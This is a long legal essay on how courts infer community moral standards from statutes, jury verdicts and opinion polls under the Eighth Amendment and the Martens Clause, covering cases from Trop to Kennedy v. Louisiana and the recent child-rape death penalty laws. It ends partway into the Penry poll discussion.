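# Opinion polls as legal evidence of moral standards, from the Eighth Amendment to AI norms

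## Two laws that refer to a community's moral standards

Some legal rules refer to a community's current moral standards instead of listing what they forbid. A court or government that applies such a rule must first establish what those standards are. Lawyers have offered evidence including statutes, jury verdicts, United Nations resolutions, expert statements and opinion polls.

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution and the Martens Clause both refer to a community's moral standards. The Eighth Amendment bans "cruel and unusual punishments", and the Martens Clause, a treaty provision, protects people in war by reference to "the dictates of public conscience". The US Supreme Court cited polls in an Eighth Amendment case, *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), when it ended the execution of people with intellectual disability. Campaigners and scholars have since cited polls under the Martens Clause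 to argue against autonomous weapons. Companies that build AI systems now also survey the public about how those systems should behave. They face a similar problem of proof, but their surveys have no basis in a constitution or treaty.

### The Eighth Amendment

The Eighth Amendment, which dates from 1791, bans cruel and unusual punishments but does not define cruelty. It originally limited only the federal government, but it now binds the states too through the Fourteenth Amendment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026). In *Weems v. United States* (1910), the Supreme Court struck down a sentence of twelve years in irons at hard labor for falsifying public records. The Court held that the ban "may acquire meaning as public opinion becomes enlightened by a humane justice", rather than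 tying it to what people thought cruel in 1791. Justice William Douglas quoted that line in *Furman v. Georgia* (1972). The line refers to public opinion that has improved, but it leaves open how a judge would tell enlightened opinion from any other kind.

The modern Eighth Amendment test comes from *Trop v. Dulles* (1958). According to Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *American Constitutionalism*, Albert Trop, an American soldier, deserted his post in Casablanca in 1944 and gave himself up the next day. A court-martial convicted him, and his dishonorable discharge cost him his citizenship under the Nationality Act of 1940. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that Congress could not take his citizenship away. Chief Justice Earl Warren, writing for himself and three colleagues, tied the amendment's meaning to "the evolving standards of decency that mark the progress of a maturing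 society". Justice William Brennan supplied the fifth vote on a different ground, that stripping deserters of citizenship had no rational connection to Congress's power to wage war. Warren's test therefore had only four votes in 1958, and its authority comes from the later majorities that adopted it.

Warren did not explain how a judge finds out what the standards of decency are. Most of his argument in *Trop v. Dulles* concerned the punishment itself. He wrote that a stateless person has lost "the right to have rights". He also noted that civilized nations were in "virtual unanimity" against statelessness as a punishment, and he set the death penalty aside partly because it was "still widely accepted". Justice Felix Frankfurter, dissenting, used the same sort of evidence to reach the opposite conclusion. He pointed out that many civilized nations took citizenship away for particular acts,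 and that some did so for desertion in wartime. Their findings differed largely because Warren was asking about statelessness and Frankfurter about loss of citizenship.

Later cases turned Warren's statement into a two-step procedure. Justice Anthony Kennedy set it out most clearly for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Graham v. Florida* (2010), which barred life sentences without parole for juveniles who had not committed homicide.

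1. The justices look at objective evidence, chiefly the laws that legislatures have passed and the sentences that courts actually impose. They ask whether it shows a national consensus, meaning that American society as a whole has rejected the punishment for a class of offenders or crimes.
2. They exercise independent judgment. Guided by precedent and by their own understanding of the amendment's text, history, meaning and purpose, they decide for themselves whether the punishment violates the Constitution.

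In *Graham* the second step was moral and practical reasoning about punishment. The majority reasoned that juveniles are less culpable than adults, that the sentence is very severe, and that none of the accepted purposes of punishment justified it. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), Justice John Paul Stevens described the same step more modestly. Where a consensus exists, he wrote, the justices ask whether they have reason to disagree with what citizens and their legislators have decided. He also wrote that the relevant standards are "those that currently prevail" and that legislation is the "clearest and most reliable objective evidence" of them.

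The Court uses this procedure when a prisoner argues that a punishment is unconstitutional for a whole class of people or crimes. If the complaint is instead that one person's prison term is too long, judges begin by comparing the gravity of the offense with the severity of the sentence. In *Miller v. Alabama* (2012), a case about mandatory life without parole for juveniles, the Court gave less weight to the number of states with such laws because it was only requiring sentencers to follow a certain process, not barring the penalty outright.

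It is unclear what would happen if the two steps disagreed. In *Strict Scrutiny Under the Eighth Amendment* (2013), the legal scholar Ian Farrell, who calls the two steps the "standard model", looked for such a case and reports that the steps agreed whenever the Court had expressly relied on both. Dissenting justices who took both steps also found that society agreed with them. Farrell infers that the justices' own moral views influence how they read the evidence. This seems a fair inference, because majority and dissent reached opposite conclusions about the same society and so cannot all have read the evidence correctly. In *Stanford v. Kentucky* (1989), four justices declined to take a separate second step, reasoning that the only alternative to society's standards was the justices' personal preferences. Farrell's finding suggests that dropping the second step would not keep those preferences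 out of the decision.

Even "consensus" is hard to define. At the oral argument in *Atkins*, Chief Justice William Rehnquist asked the prisoner's lawyer what the word meant. The lawyer answered that a consensus exists when the American people "have reached a settled judgment". The lawyer was then asked how the U.S. Supreme Court should go about "figuring out when that occurs", including how many states had to be on one side and whether their population made any difference.

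The test remains in force. As SCOTUSblog reported, a brief in *Hamm v. Smith* urged the Court to abandon it, but the Court dismissed the case in May 2026 without deciding it. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that *Atkins* has no basis in the Constitution's text or history.

### The Martens Clause

The Martens Clause began as a way around a deadlock at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, according to *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict* (Ticehurst 1997). Delegates could not agree on the status of civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. The large military powers wanted to treat them as *francs-tireurs*, irregular fighters whom an army could execute, while smaller states wanted them to count as lawful combatants. The Russian delegate, Fyodor Martens, read out a declaration that left the dispute open. It provided that, until states had a more complete code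 of the laws of war, people in situations the new regulations did not cover would keep the protection of international law, as it resulted from the usages of civilized nations, "the laws of humanity" and "the requirements of the public conscience". A Belgian delegate who had objected to some of the draft provisions was able to vote for them once the conference had adopted the declaration.

States have repeated the clause many times since, including in the Hague Convention of 1907 and the Geneva Conventions of 1949. In 1977 they moved it from the draft preamble of Additional Protocol I, which supplements the Geneva Conventions, into the body of the treaty. Where no treaty specifically addresses a case, Article 1(2) keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of international legal principles, which rest on established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public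 conscience" (quoted in Staiano 2025, *Principles of Humanity*).

Martens offered his clause as a stopgap, and *The Modern Relevance of the Martens Clause* raises the question of whether anyone meant it to last. Russia argued in the 1990s that the clause was redundant because the treaties of 1949 and 1977 had supplied a complete code. Ticehurst's good reply is that those same treaties restate the clause.

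The clause's effect is much less certain. In a 2017 post on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the philosopher Robert Sparrow sorts interpretations of the clause into narrow, moderate and broad. Whether evidence about public conscience has any legal use depends on the interpretation.

On the narrow reading, the clause only confirms that customary international law still binds states after they sign a treaty. Custom consists of what states do in the belief that the law requires it, so a lawyer proves it from the conduct and statements of governments, not from the views of ordinary people. Powerful states have tended to prefer this reading. The United Kingdom defended it before the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, when it considered the legality of nuclear weapons in 1996. Britain conceded that the absence of a treaty ban did not make the weapons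 lawful, but argued that anyone claiming they were unlawful had to find a prohibition in custom. Sparrow objects that the clause names public conscience alongside custom, and that the most natural reading treats public conscience as a separate source of law.

On the moderate reading, the clause creates no prohibitions itself but helps lawyers interpret existing treaty rules. If a rule has more than one possible meaning, they can consider humanity and public conscience in choosing between them. Proof of what the public conscience requires would then matter only when a treaty rule is ambiguous.

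On the broad reading, humanity and public conscience are sources of law in themselves, and a weapon could be unlawful because it offends them even if no treaty or custom forbids it. Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen took this view in his dissent in the nuclear weapons case. He wrote that if the clause merely reminded states of rules that exist elsewhere, it was hard to see what rule of conduct it laid down. He thought public conscience could be proved, and looked for evidence of it in UN General Assembly resolutions. The British lawyer Christopher Greenwood considered the broad reading impracticable because he thought public conscience was "too vague a concept" to support a separate rule of law. A poll could help make a weapon illegal only under the broad reading, and Human Rights Watch's argument against autonomous weapons depends on that reading.

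The International Court of Justice did not choose between the readings. It called the clause "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology" but did not explain how it should work in practice. The disagreement has not narrowed much since. In a 2025 Articles of War post, *Study 2.0 Featuring the Martens Clause*, Paulina Rob finds three variants of the narrow reading alone. She also notes that the ICRC left the clause out of its large 2005 study of customary law, apparently because lawyers disagreed so much about its content.

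### Who applies the clause, and to what

No single court interprets the Martens Clause the way the US Supreme Court interprets the Eighth Amendment. It is mostly states that apply it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, in some or all circumstances. A government's own lawyers carry out this review, and the protocol does not specify what part the Martens Clause should play in it. Staiano reports that Australia is one of the few states that explicitly include humanity and public conscience among their criteria, but Australia specified in 2018 that it reads the clause narrowly, as preserving customary law. An Australian reviewer would therefore have no legal use for a poll. The ICRC, whose position is closer to the broad reading, holds that a weapon not covered by existing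 rules is contrary to the clause if it inherently contravenes the principles of humanity or the dictates of public conscience. Staiano rejects that position because states do not agree on what the clause means.

International courts occasionally invoke the clause as a supporting argument. In 1996 the International Court of Justice used it to confirm that the existing law of war applies to nuclear weapons. A trial chamber of the International Criminal Court relied on it in the case of Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese militia commander, to infer that the law of war exists to reduce suffering. The chamber concluded from this that the ban on rape and sexual slavery also protects members of the perpetrator's own armed force. As Staiano describes them, neither decision depended on evidence of public opinion.

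The clause has drawn new attention because of autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. This definition excludes software that recommends targets to a person who then decides whether to attack, although Staiano warns that the person's role can shrink to almost nothing when operators trust the software too readily. Whether a machine can make the judgments that the law of war requires, such as telling a civilian from a combatant, is partly a technical question. The appeal to public conscience is a separate argument, and its supporters could make it even against a machine that made those judgments well.

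### What people say, what a community holds, and what is right

It is easy to confuse three questions when arguing about polls under either law. The first is what people say, which a survey can answer for a given wording on a given day. The second is what the community's moral standard is. Eighth Amendment cases and the moderate and broad readings of the Martens Clause depend on that standard, but no survey measures it directly. The third is what is right, since a whole community can agree on a standard and be mistaken.

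Inferring a community's standard from what people say or do can go wrong, and Farrell shows how this happens with statutes. A state may have no death penalty for some crime because executions cost too much, because a few legislators stopped the bill in committee, or because the legislature expected the courts to strike it down. None of these would show that the state's people thought the penalty unjust. A poll avoids that problem by asking people directly, but Sparrow distinguishes "the conscience of the public", a mere sum of opinions, from "the public conscience", the conclusions of an open debate in which people have to give one another reasons. On his account, a survey in which most respondents find autonomous weapons disturbing isn't enough to establish the public conscience. Anyone who thinks a community's standard is simply the majority's opinion will see no need for more than a poll,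 and much of the dispute over polls is about whether that view is right.

Showing that a community holds a moral standard does not show that the standard is right. Farrell gives the example of the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection of the laws. Hardly anyone who reads that guarantee in a modern light would say that a ban on interracial marriage violates it only once enough states have permitted such marriages. The Eighth Amendment test partly allows for this distinction, because justices who have found a consensus must still ask whether they agree with it. The Martens Clause has no equivalent step. Sparrow acknowledges that its "principles of humanity", which might look like a check on public feeling, have a more specific meaning in the law of war, roughly that the means of fighting are not unlimited.

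Ticehurst calls the dictates of public conscience "an objective means of determining natural law", so in his view we can learn what is right by finding out what the community believes. Warren's phrase about a "maturing society" implies a weaker form of the same assumption, that standards of decency improve as they change. The phrase gives a judge little help if public opinion moves toward harsher punishments.

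## State laws and jury verdicts as evidence

The Supreme Court starts with state laws because elected legislators pass them and anyone can check what they provide. In *Coker v. Georgia* (1977), a Georgia jury had sentenced Ehrlich Coker, an escaped prisoner, to death for rape. Justice Byron White, writing for four justices, found that no other state authorized death for the rape of an adult woman. He also considered what legislatures had done since *Furman v. Georgia*, which invalidated nearly every death penalty law in the country five years earlier. Legislatures that wanted a death penalty had to pass a new law and decide which crimes to include. Rape had been a capital crime in 16 states just before *Furman*. Only three of them made the rape of an adult woman capital again, and two of those three left it out when they had to rewrite their laws a second time. These recent choices were better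 evidence than a count of state laws, which can include old statutes that nobody has bothered to repeal.

Later counts were less clear. In *Enmund v. Florida* (1982), Earl Enmund had waited in a car while two accomplices robbed and killed an elderly couple. White, now writing for a majority, counted 36 jurisdictions with the death penalty, including the federal government, and found that only eight allowed it simply for taking part in a robbery in which someone else killed. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissenting, counted 23 states that would allow the execution of a person who had neither killed nor meant to kill. Both were reading the same statutes, but O'Connor treated more of the laws that set further conditions, such as additional aggravating circumstances, as support for the punishment. The result can therefore depend on how a judge defines the punishment before counting the states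 that allow it.

The table gives the counts in the main cases, with percentages added. *Stanford v. Kentucky* (1989) appears twice because it covered offenders aged 16 and 17.

| Case | Punishment | Death penalty jurisdictions against | All jurisdictions against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coker* (1977) | Death for rape of an adult woman | All but Georgia | 49 of 50 (98%) | Barred |
| *Enmund* (1982) | Death for an accomplice who did not kill or mean to | 28 of 36 (78%) | 42 of 50 (84%) | Barred |
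| *Stanford* (1989) | Death for crimes committed at 16 | 15 of 37 (41%) | 30 of 51 (59%) | Allowed |
| *Stanford* (1989) | Death for crimes committed at 17 | 12 of 37 (32%) | 27 of 51 (53%) | Allowed |
| *Atkins* (2002) | Death for people with intellectual disability | 18 of 38 (47%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | Barred |
| *Roper* (2005) | Death for crimes committed under 18 | 18 of 38 (47%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | Barred |
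| *Kennedy* (2008) | Death for rape of a child | 30 of 36 (83%) | 44 of 50 (88%) | Barred |
| *Graham* (2010) | Life without parole for juveniles who did not kill | Does not apply | 13 of 50 (26%) | Barred |

No single percentage of all jurisdictions separates the punishments the Court barred from those it allowed, because *Graham* barred one that only 26% had rejected. In the death penalty cases, the barred punishments had higher rejection rates than the allowed ones, but the gap is narrow, at 47% against 41% of death penalty jurisdictions and 60% against 59% of all jurisdictions. Justice William Brennan, dissenting in *Stanford*, counted 30 jurisdictions, including the District of Columbia, that would not execute someone for a crime committed at 16. Thirty states were enough for the majority in *Atkins v. Virginia*, and again in *Roper v. Simmons*, which ended the death penalty for crimes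 committed under 18. By then some states had changed their laws, and the Court had also changed how it counted states.

### Which states to count

When the Court decided *Atkins*, 38 states had the death penalty, and 18 of them (47%) barred the execution of people with intellectual disability. Adding the 12 states with no death penalty gives 30 of 50, or 60%. Justice Stevens counted all 50 states in his majority opinion. In dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia counted only the 38 with the death penalty and asked how 47% could amount to a consensus. He thought even 18 was too high, because 11 of those states' laws covered only later crimes or convictions, so only seven states would spare every such prisoner.

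Scalia argued that the twelve states without the death penalty should not be counted because their legislatures never had to decide whether intellectual disability makes someone less culpable. A state could have given up executions to save money or to avoid killing an innocent person. In *Stanford* he compared counting such states to finding a consensus that betting on cockfights is inhumane by including every state that bans all betting, and in *Roper* to asking the Amish about electric cars.

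The best reply is *Eighth Amendment Mathematics (Part One)*, by the law professors Amar and Amar (2002). They point out that people who dislike gambling usually have reasons unrelated to the treatment of chickens, but people who oppose all executions also oppose executing people with intellectual disability, often more strongly. They imagine a country in which 47 states have abolished the death penalty and two of the remaining three execute people with intellectual disability. Such executions would be very unusual in any ordinary sense, yet on Scalia's method two-thirds of the relevant states would support them. They add that if an abolitionist state brought back the death penalty only for criminal masterminds with genius IQs, Scalia would have to start counting it as a state that protects people with intellectual disability.

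New York restored its death penalty in 1995 and exempted people with intellectual disability in the same law. Scalia counted only states with the death penalty, so under his method New York's refusal to execute them became evidence of American opinion only when that law passed.

The larger denominator fits the amendment better, since "unusual" describes how common a punishment is in the whole country. But it makes every challenge to the death penalty easier by the same amount. With twelve abolitionist states in the count, a prisoner in 2002 needed only 14 of the other 38 to reach a majority of the fifty. Now that 27 states have the death penalty, a prisoner would need only three of them. A majority made up mostly of abolitionist states shows that Americans are giving up executions, but it is weak evidence about any particular class of offender.

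Precedent did not settle the matter. Scalia had put his rule against counting abolitionist states in a footnote to the majority opinion in *Stanford*, but Stevens quoted *Penry v. Lynaugh*, decided the same day, in which the Court seemed to count those states when it considered intellectual disability.

Stevens and Scalia both counted each state equally. Scalia called it "quite absurd" to adjust for population, because what mattered was agreement among sovereign states. Amar and Amar disagree, noting that California had almost seventy times as many people as Wyoming. If the 25 largest states banned a punishment, it would be rare in America whatever the 25 smallest did. This objection also weakens Stevens's count, since his 30 states held less than 60% of the population and the abolitionist ones were smaller than average. He did cite a federal law that exempted people with intellectual disability,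 and larger states have more say in Congress. But if the standard is American society's and not its governments', it is hard to see why a Wyoming resident should count for so much more than a Californian, which doesn't happen in an opinion poll.

Stevens also gave weight to the large majorities by which many legislatures had passed their bans. Scalia thought this absurd too. Amar and Amar reply that the Eighth Amendment itself needed a two-thirds vote in each house of Congress, and that lopsided votes suggest legislators sensed strong feeling among their constituents. They caution that some legislators vote insincerely once they know a bill will pass.

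### The direction of change

Thirteen years before *Atkins*, the U.S. Supreme Court had reached the opposite result in *Penry*. It found that two states with a death penalty exempted people with intellectual disability and that 14 states had no death penalty, and it held that these were too few to show a national consensus. By 2002, 18 states with a death penalty had the exemption. In *Atkins*, the Court placed less weight on that number than on "the consistency of the direction of change."

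Stevens also reasoned that laws against crime are far more popular than laws that protect violent criminals, so a legislature that passes a protective law is acting against its usual incentives. No state had gone back to allowing these executions, which the U.S. Supreme Court counted as part of the evidence. A trend may also show a change of opinion earlier than the total number of states does, since legislatures are slow and most have other things to do.

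Scalia replied that change could hardly have gone in any other direction, because every death penalty state had once allowed the executions and any new law was bound to restrict them. He is right that the direction alone proves little. But his argument does not explain why sixteen more death penalty states passed such laws in thirteen years, which is a lot of legislation on a subject that wins few votes.

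In *Roper* the trend was much weaker. Five states had stopped allowing the execution of juvenile offenders in the 15 years since *Stanford*, four by statute and one by court decision. Justice Anthony Kennedy still called the change significant and said the pace was slower because more states had barred the practice to begin with.

Three years after *Roper*, Justice Kennedy had to consider a trend toward harsher punishment. Louisiana had sentenced Patrick Kennedy to death for raping his eight-year-old stepdaughter. The Supreme Court's *Kennedy v. Louisiana* recounts that the state had made child rape a capital crime again in 1995 and that five other states had followed, while 44 had not. Louisiana argued that six states in thirteen years showed a consistent direction of change. Justice Kennedy answered that this was not comparable to the evidence in *Roper*, and he did not decide how much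 weight a real trend toward more executions would carry.

So the Court counted five states moving toward leniency as a trend, but not six moving toward severity. One defense is that the five brought the total in *Roper* to 30, whereas the six were the whole total in *Kennedy*. But then the totals decide both cases, and the direction of change adds very little. Stevens's point about incentives could also justify the difference, since a harsh law is easy to pass and is therefore weaker evidence of moral standards. If it does justify the difference, though, the test would hardly ever register a change toward harsher standards.

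### Jury verdicts and rare sentences

Statutes show what legislatures permit, and jury verdicts add evidence of what citizens do when faced with a real defendant. In *Gregg v. Georgia* (1976), which allowed executions to resume, three justices called the jury "a significant and reliable objective index of contemporary values."

But capital juries are not a fair sample of the community. Under *Witherspoon v. Illinois* (1968), a court may exclude people who would never vote for death, so the remaining jurors are more willing to impose it than their neighbors. Their repeated refusal to impose a sentence is therefore strong evidence against it, while their willingness to impose one is weaker evidence in its favor. Jurors also see only the cases that prosecutors bring. Amar and Amar would also count the choices of prosecutors, governors, and parole boards, because legislatures often write criminal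 laws broadly, expecting officials to soften them in practice.

The main difficulty is that jury verdicts can be read in more than one way, as in *Coker*. The Georgia Supreme Court had reviewed 63 rape cases since 1973, and juries had imposed death in six of them. Georgia argued that its juries were reserving the penalty for the worst rapes. White conceded that the figures did not prove that jurors thought death excessive for every rape, but he still gave weight to their having declined to impose it at least nine times out of ten.

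In *Enmund* White had much more data. He found that of 362 executions for homicide in reported cases since 1954, six were of people who had taken part in a felony but had not done the killing, all in 1955. In October 1981, death row held 796 people convicted of homicide. Of the 739 with adequate records, only three, including Enmund, had been absent from the killing and had no proven part in a plan to kill. O'Connor replied that nobody knew how many accomplices could have received a death sentence, or how often prosecutors had asked for one. This gap is serious because three death sentences out of ten requests would mean something quite different from three out of a thousand.

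When juries rarely impose a punishment, people may reject it or may want it only for the worst cases. Scalia chose the second explanation in *Stanford*. He wrote that the same considerations that lead some people to think juveniles should never be executed probably lead prosecutors and juries to think it should happen rarely. Justice Clarence Thomas made the same argument in *Graham v. Florida*, where he said that the rarity of a punishment shows only a consensus that it should be rare.

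Comparing offenders whose crimes were equally bad can help tell the two explanations apart. If juries are only reserving a sentence for the worst cases, the worst offenders in the protected class should receive it about as often as the worst offenders outside it, whereas if juries reject the sentence for that class, even its worst offenders should rarely receive it. Amar and Amar propose a similar test for *Atkins*. The majority had noted that only five states were known to have executed anyone with an IQ below 70 since *Penry*. Scalia thought this might just reflect how few such convicts there were. Amar and Amar say that answering him would require showing that these convicts were less likely than others to be executed, and that this was because of a special reluctance to execute them. The justices have seldom had such figures.

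*Graham* relied on sentencing practice more heavily than any other case. Thirty-seven states allowed life without parole for juveniles who had not killed, so a count of statutes favored the punishment by almost three to one. But Justice Kennedy found only 123 prisoners serving such a sentence, 77 in Florida and 46 in ten other states. The remaining 26 states allowed the sentence but had no prisoners serving it. Kennedy also tried to supply the comparison missing in *Enmund* by comparing these figures with the hundreds of thousands of juveniles whom police arrest in a year for serious crimes other than homicide. Arrests are a crude measure, since most of those arrested would never have faced a life sentence.

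He had a better argument about the statutes themselves. Many states had made it easier to try juveniles in adult courts, where adult penalties applied automatically, so a state could allow the sentence without its legislature ever having considered whether a child should receive it. Scalia had made a similar complaint about counting abolitionist states on the other side, since their legislatures had not decided the specific question either. After accepting this argument in *Graham*, the Court had less reason to be confident about any count of statutes.

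### The federal law that the Court overlooked

The Supreme Court's count of laws in *Kennedy* was inaccurate. After listing the states, the Court considered federal law. A 1994 act had extended the federal death penalty to more crimes, including some other than homicide, but not to child rape. Justice Kennedy added the federal government to the 44 states and wrote that 45 jurisdictions could not have executed the prisoner for this crime.

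Justice Kennedy had missed a more recent law, the defense authorization act for 2006, in which Congress made the rape of a child a separate offense under military law and kept death as a possible punishment. None of the briefs mentioned it. A military lawyer pointed out the mistake on a blog within days of the decision, and Louisiana asked the Court to rehear the case.

The Supreme Court refused to rehear *Kennedy v. Louisiana* on October 1, 2008, and modified its opinion the same day, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Featured Supreme Court Opinions*. In a statement attached to the refusal, reprinted in the Court's *Kennedy v. Louisiana* (2008), Justice Kennedy wrote that military law did not cast doubt on the consensus in civilian cases. Earlier decisions about civilian punishments had not relied on military law. He left open whether the Eighth Amendment might apply differently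 to soldiers.

Scalia also voted against a rehearing, but he criticized the majority. According to LexPlug's *Kennedy v. Louisiana*, a summary for law students, he wrote that the new evidence destroyed the majority's factual premise but was "irrelevant" to the result because the result rested on the majority's own views.

Justice Kennedy's answer is adequate on the numbers, since 44 states were still a majority despite one military statute, and soldiers do live under harsher rules. It is less convincing as an account of how the Court uses evidence. The majority had treated Congress's silence in 1994 as a sign of what Americans thought, but when it learned that Congress had passed a statute in 2006, it found a reason why the statute did not matter. The episode also shows how easily a count can go wrong. Statutes are public and the parties had good reason to find this one, yet the lawyers on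 both sides and all nine justices missed it.

### Whether legislatures can reverse a finding of consensus

A mistake in counting state laws can last, because a constitutional ruling affects the laws that later justices will count. O'Connor gave an example in *Thompson v. Oklahoma* (1988), a case about executing offenders under 16. By 1972 the United States had gone several years without an execution, and a judge might reasonably have concluded that Americans had rejected the death penalty. Then *Furman* struck down the existing laws, and at least 35 states passed new ones within four years. They could because no majority in *Furman* had held that the death penalty was always unconstitutional. If the Court had declared a national consensus against it, O'Connor wrote, legislatures would very likely have been unable to bring it back, and the error would have been "frozen into constitutional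 law."

Justice Samuel Alito argued in his *Kennedy* dissent that *Coker* had discouraged states from allowing the death penalty for child rape. *Coker* concerned an adult victim, but parts of Justice White's opinion referred to rape in general, and many legislators and judges took it to rule out death for any rape. Alito therefore thought the lack of a death penalty for child rape in 44 states reflected what lawyers believed the Constitution allowed rather than what people believed was right. Justice Kennedy answered that *Coker* was clear enough in limiting its holding to the rape of adult women, and that there was little sign legislatures had misread it. Whether they had was hard to prove, because a legislature that never debates a bill leaves no record of its reasons.

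*Kennedy* barred the death penalty for child rape too clearly to be misread, but states have since passed laws allowing it. Florida did so in 2023. Tennessee followed in 2024 and Idaho, Oklahoma and Arkansas in 2025, according to Briefly's *Florida cases seeking death penalty for child sex abuse could test precedent*. Alabama's governor signed a law in February 2026. Mississippi's took effect in July, making it the seventh state in this group, Death Penalty Focus' *In brief* (2026) reported.

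Some sponsors are open about their purpose. Matt Simpson, the representative who sponsored Alabama's bill, wants the Supreme Court to revisit *Kennedy*, as Alabama Public Radio reported in *Alabama enacts death penalty law for child rapists* (2026). He expects the justices to be less likely to see such laws as an outlier if more states have them, and he hopes Alabama's law will help Florida's prosecutors. A Mississippi legislator told a local station that the White House had suggested the bill there as part of a coordinated effort to bring the issue back before the Court, according to Hands Off Cain (2026), which opposes the death penalty. Louisiana's Attorney General and her counterparts in other states already cite the new laws as proof that there is no true national consensus.

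These laws show that a ruling does not stop legislatures altogether, so O'Connor's fear was too strong in that respect. But they are poor evidence of what people in those states believe, because the votes can understate or overstate support for the penalty. Some legislators who favor the penalty will vote against a law that courts are bound to block. One Alabama opponent called it "fiscally irresponsible" to make taxpayers defend such a law when they were struggling to pay for gas and milk. Other legislators can easily vote for it because they know that nobody will be executed under it unless the Supreme Court overturns its ruling. The Alabama House passed an earlier version by 86 votes to 5, and it is impossible to know how many of the 86 would have voted the same way if executions were going to follow. Legislators who know that the Court counts statutes can also pass them to influence the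 count. Stevens could treat the laws in *Atkins* as separate decisions by each state, which is harder to do with bills that a national campaign has encouraged.

The record of verdicts is even harder to change. The Court noted in 2008 that nobody had been executed for rape since 1964 (Vega, 2026, *Judge tests ‘evolving standards of decency’ doctrine*), and nobody can be while *Kennedy* stands. Only Florida appears to be seeking death sentences under its new law. In the first such case, in 2023, the defendant pleaded guilty and received life in prison, so no jury had to decide. Mississippi's law allows a death sentence without a unanimous jury, which the state does not permit for any other capital crime (Death Penalty Information Center, *At Suggestion of the Trump Administration Mississippi Enacts New Capital Sexual Battery*). Verdicts there would be less useful as evidence because a death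 sentence would show less agreement among jurors.

Even if the new laws are given full weight, the Court's count of states still supports *Kennedy*. Oklahoma was already among the six states in 2008, so if the other five have kept their statutes, twelve states now authorize the penalty. That is 24% of all states and 44% of the 27 that have the death penalty. The remaining 38 outnumber the 30 that were enough in *Atkins* and *Roper*. But the direction of change has reversed. Seven states have passed these laws in about three years, which is faster than any change Louisiana could cite in 2008 and much faster than the five states in fifteen years that Justice Kennedy thought significant in *Roper*. A judge who gives weight to trends that favor prisoners ought to give weight to this one too, or explain why laws passed to influence the Court should count for less.

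### Judge Divine's opinion

A federal trial judge has now argued that the trend matters. In June 2026, Judge Joshua Divine of the Eastern District of Missouri sentenced Anthony Moore to 20 years for receiving child pornography. Moore had obtained nude photographs from a girl and engaged in sex acts with her from the time she was 13, according to *Jefferson County Man Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison for Sex* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Missouri, 2026). Twenty years was the maximum sentence, but Divine attached a 23-page order arguing that Supreme Court precedent permits the death penalty for sexual offenses against children.

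The Volokh Conspiracy's *It Is Time To Revisit Kennedy v. Louisiana* quotes Divine's argument at length. The test in *Kennedy* was based on the norms that "currently prevail," he argues, so the result described the country in 2008. Since then, at least six states have passed new laws. Divine writes that sexual offenses against children have also risen sharply, and that images of the abuse can stay online for decades. In his view, policymakers may therefore decide that the most severe penalty is now the most decent one. He concludes that the Constitution permits it unless an offender can meet "an extraordinarily demanding evidentiary burden." St. Louis Magazine's *Federal judge says people with child porn could get the death penalty* quotes another passage, in which he writes that society can "evolve" to take crime more seriously.

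Divine's first argument is stronger than his critics allow. If a rule depends on a fact about present society, it is reasonable to ask whether the fact still holds, and Missouri's supreme court has done this before. In 2003 it decided that a consensus against executing juvenile offenders had formed since *Stanford*, and it set aside Christopher Simmons's death sentence even though *Stanford* allowed it. The US Supreme Court affirmed that decision in *Roper*. Scalia complained that the majority had not even rebuked the Missouri judges for ignoring a binding precedent. People who welcomed the Missouri court's reasoning in 2003 cannot easily object to Divine's just because it favors harsher punishment.

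The rest of his argument is weaker. A rise in crime might lead people to favor a harsher penalty, but Divine treats it as evidence that they already do. Six states are also far from a majority. He responds by placing the burden of proof on the offender, so that the penalty is lawful whenever the evidence is unclear. *Stanford* gives him some support, since it required prisoners to prove a consensus. But Patrick Kennedy did prove one, and if every later defendant had to prove it again while states were passing laws to change the count, the ruling in his case would soon stop protecting defendants.

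Divine also needs more than a new count of state laws, because the Supreme Court rested *Kennedy* "both on consensus and our own independent judgment." That judgment relied partly on warnings from social workers and groups that help victims of sexual assault that a death penalty would put children in more danger, and the passage of new statutes doesn't show that those warnings were wrong.

Michael Wolff, a former chief justice of the Missouri Supreme Court, told St. Louis Magazine that the order had "almost nothing" to do with Moore's case. The Volokh Conspiracy post welcomes the order, even though it calls the consensus test nonsense. It argues that lower courts are entitled to apply the test as the Supreme Court wrote it and leave the justices to deal with the result.

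No challenge to *Kennedy* had reached the Supreme Court by February 2026, according to PolitiFact. Three of the four dissenters from 2008 are still on the Court, but none of the majority is. *The Court Must Keep Kennedy* (2025), a law review article, warns that overruling the case would be the first time the Court had expanded the death penalty under this test. That is nearly right, but *Tison v. Arizona* (1987) loosened the rule in *Enmund* by allowing the death penalty for accomplices who played a major part in a felony and showed reckless indifference to life.

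The justices may not need a new consensus to overrule *Kennedy*. In *257. Public Executions and the Eighth Amendment*, the legal scholar Vladeck describes how the Court has moved, since Justice Kennedy retired in 2018, toward asking which punishments were acceptable in 1791. Under that approach, it would not matter whether six states or forty had passed a law like Alabama's.

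## Opinion polls in Penry and Atkins

Polls show what Americans think more directly than state laws or jury verdicts do. Lawyers for Johnny Paul Penry, a Texas prisoner with intellectual disability, cited polls in 1989 to argue that a national consensus had formed against executing people like him, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument. In 2002 the Court cited polls when it found such a consensus in *Atkins v. Virginia*, and three justices objected to its use of them.

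### The refusals of 1989

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Penry v. Lynaugh*, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor described three of the polls. In Texas, 86% of respondents supported the death penalty, but 73% opposed it for people with intellectual disability. In Florida, 71% opposed these executions and 12% favored them. In Georgia, 66% opposed them, 17% favored them, and 16% said it depended on how severe the disability was. Penry also cited a resolution against the executions by the AAMR, an association of professionals who work with people with intellectual disability.

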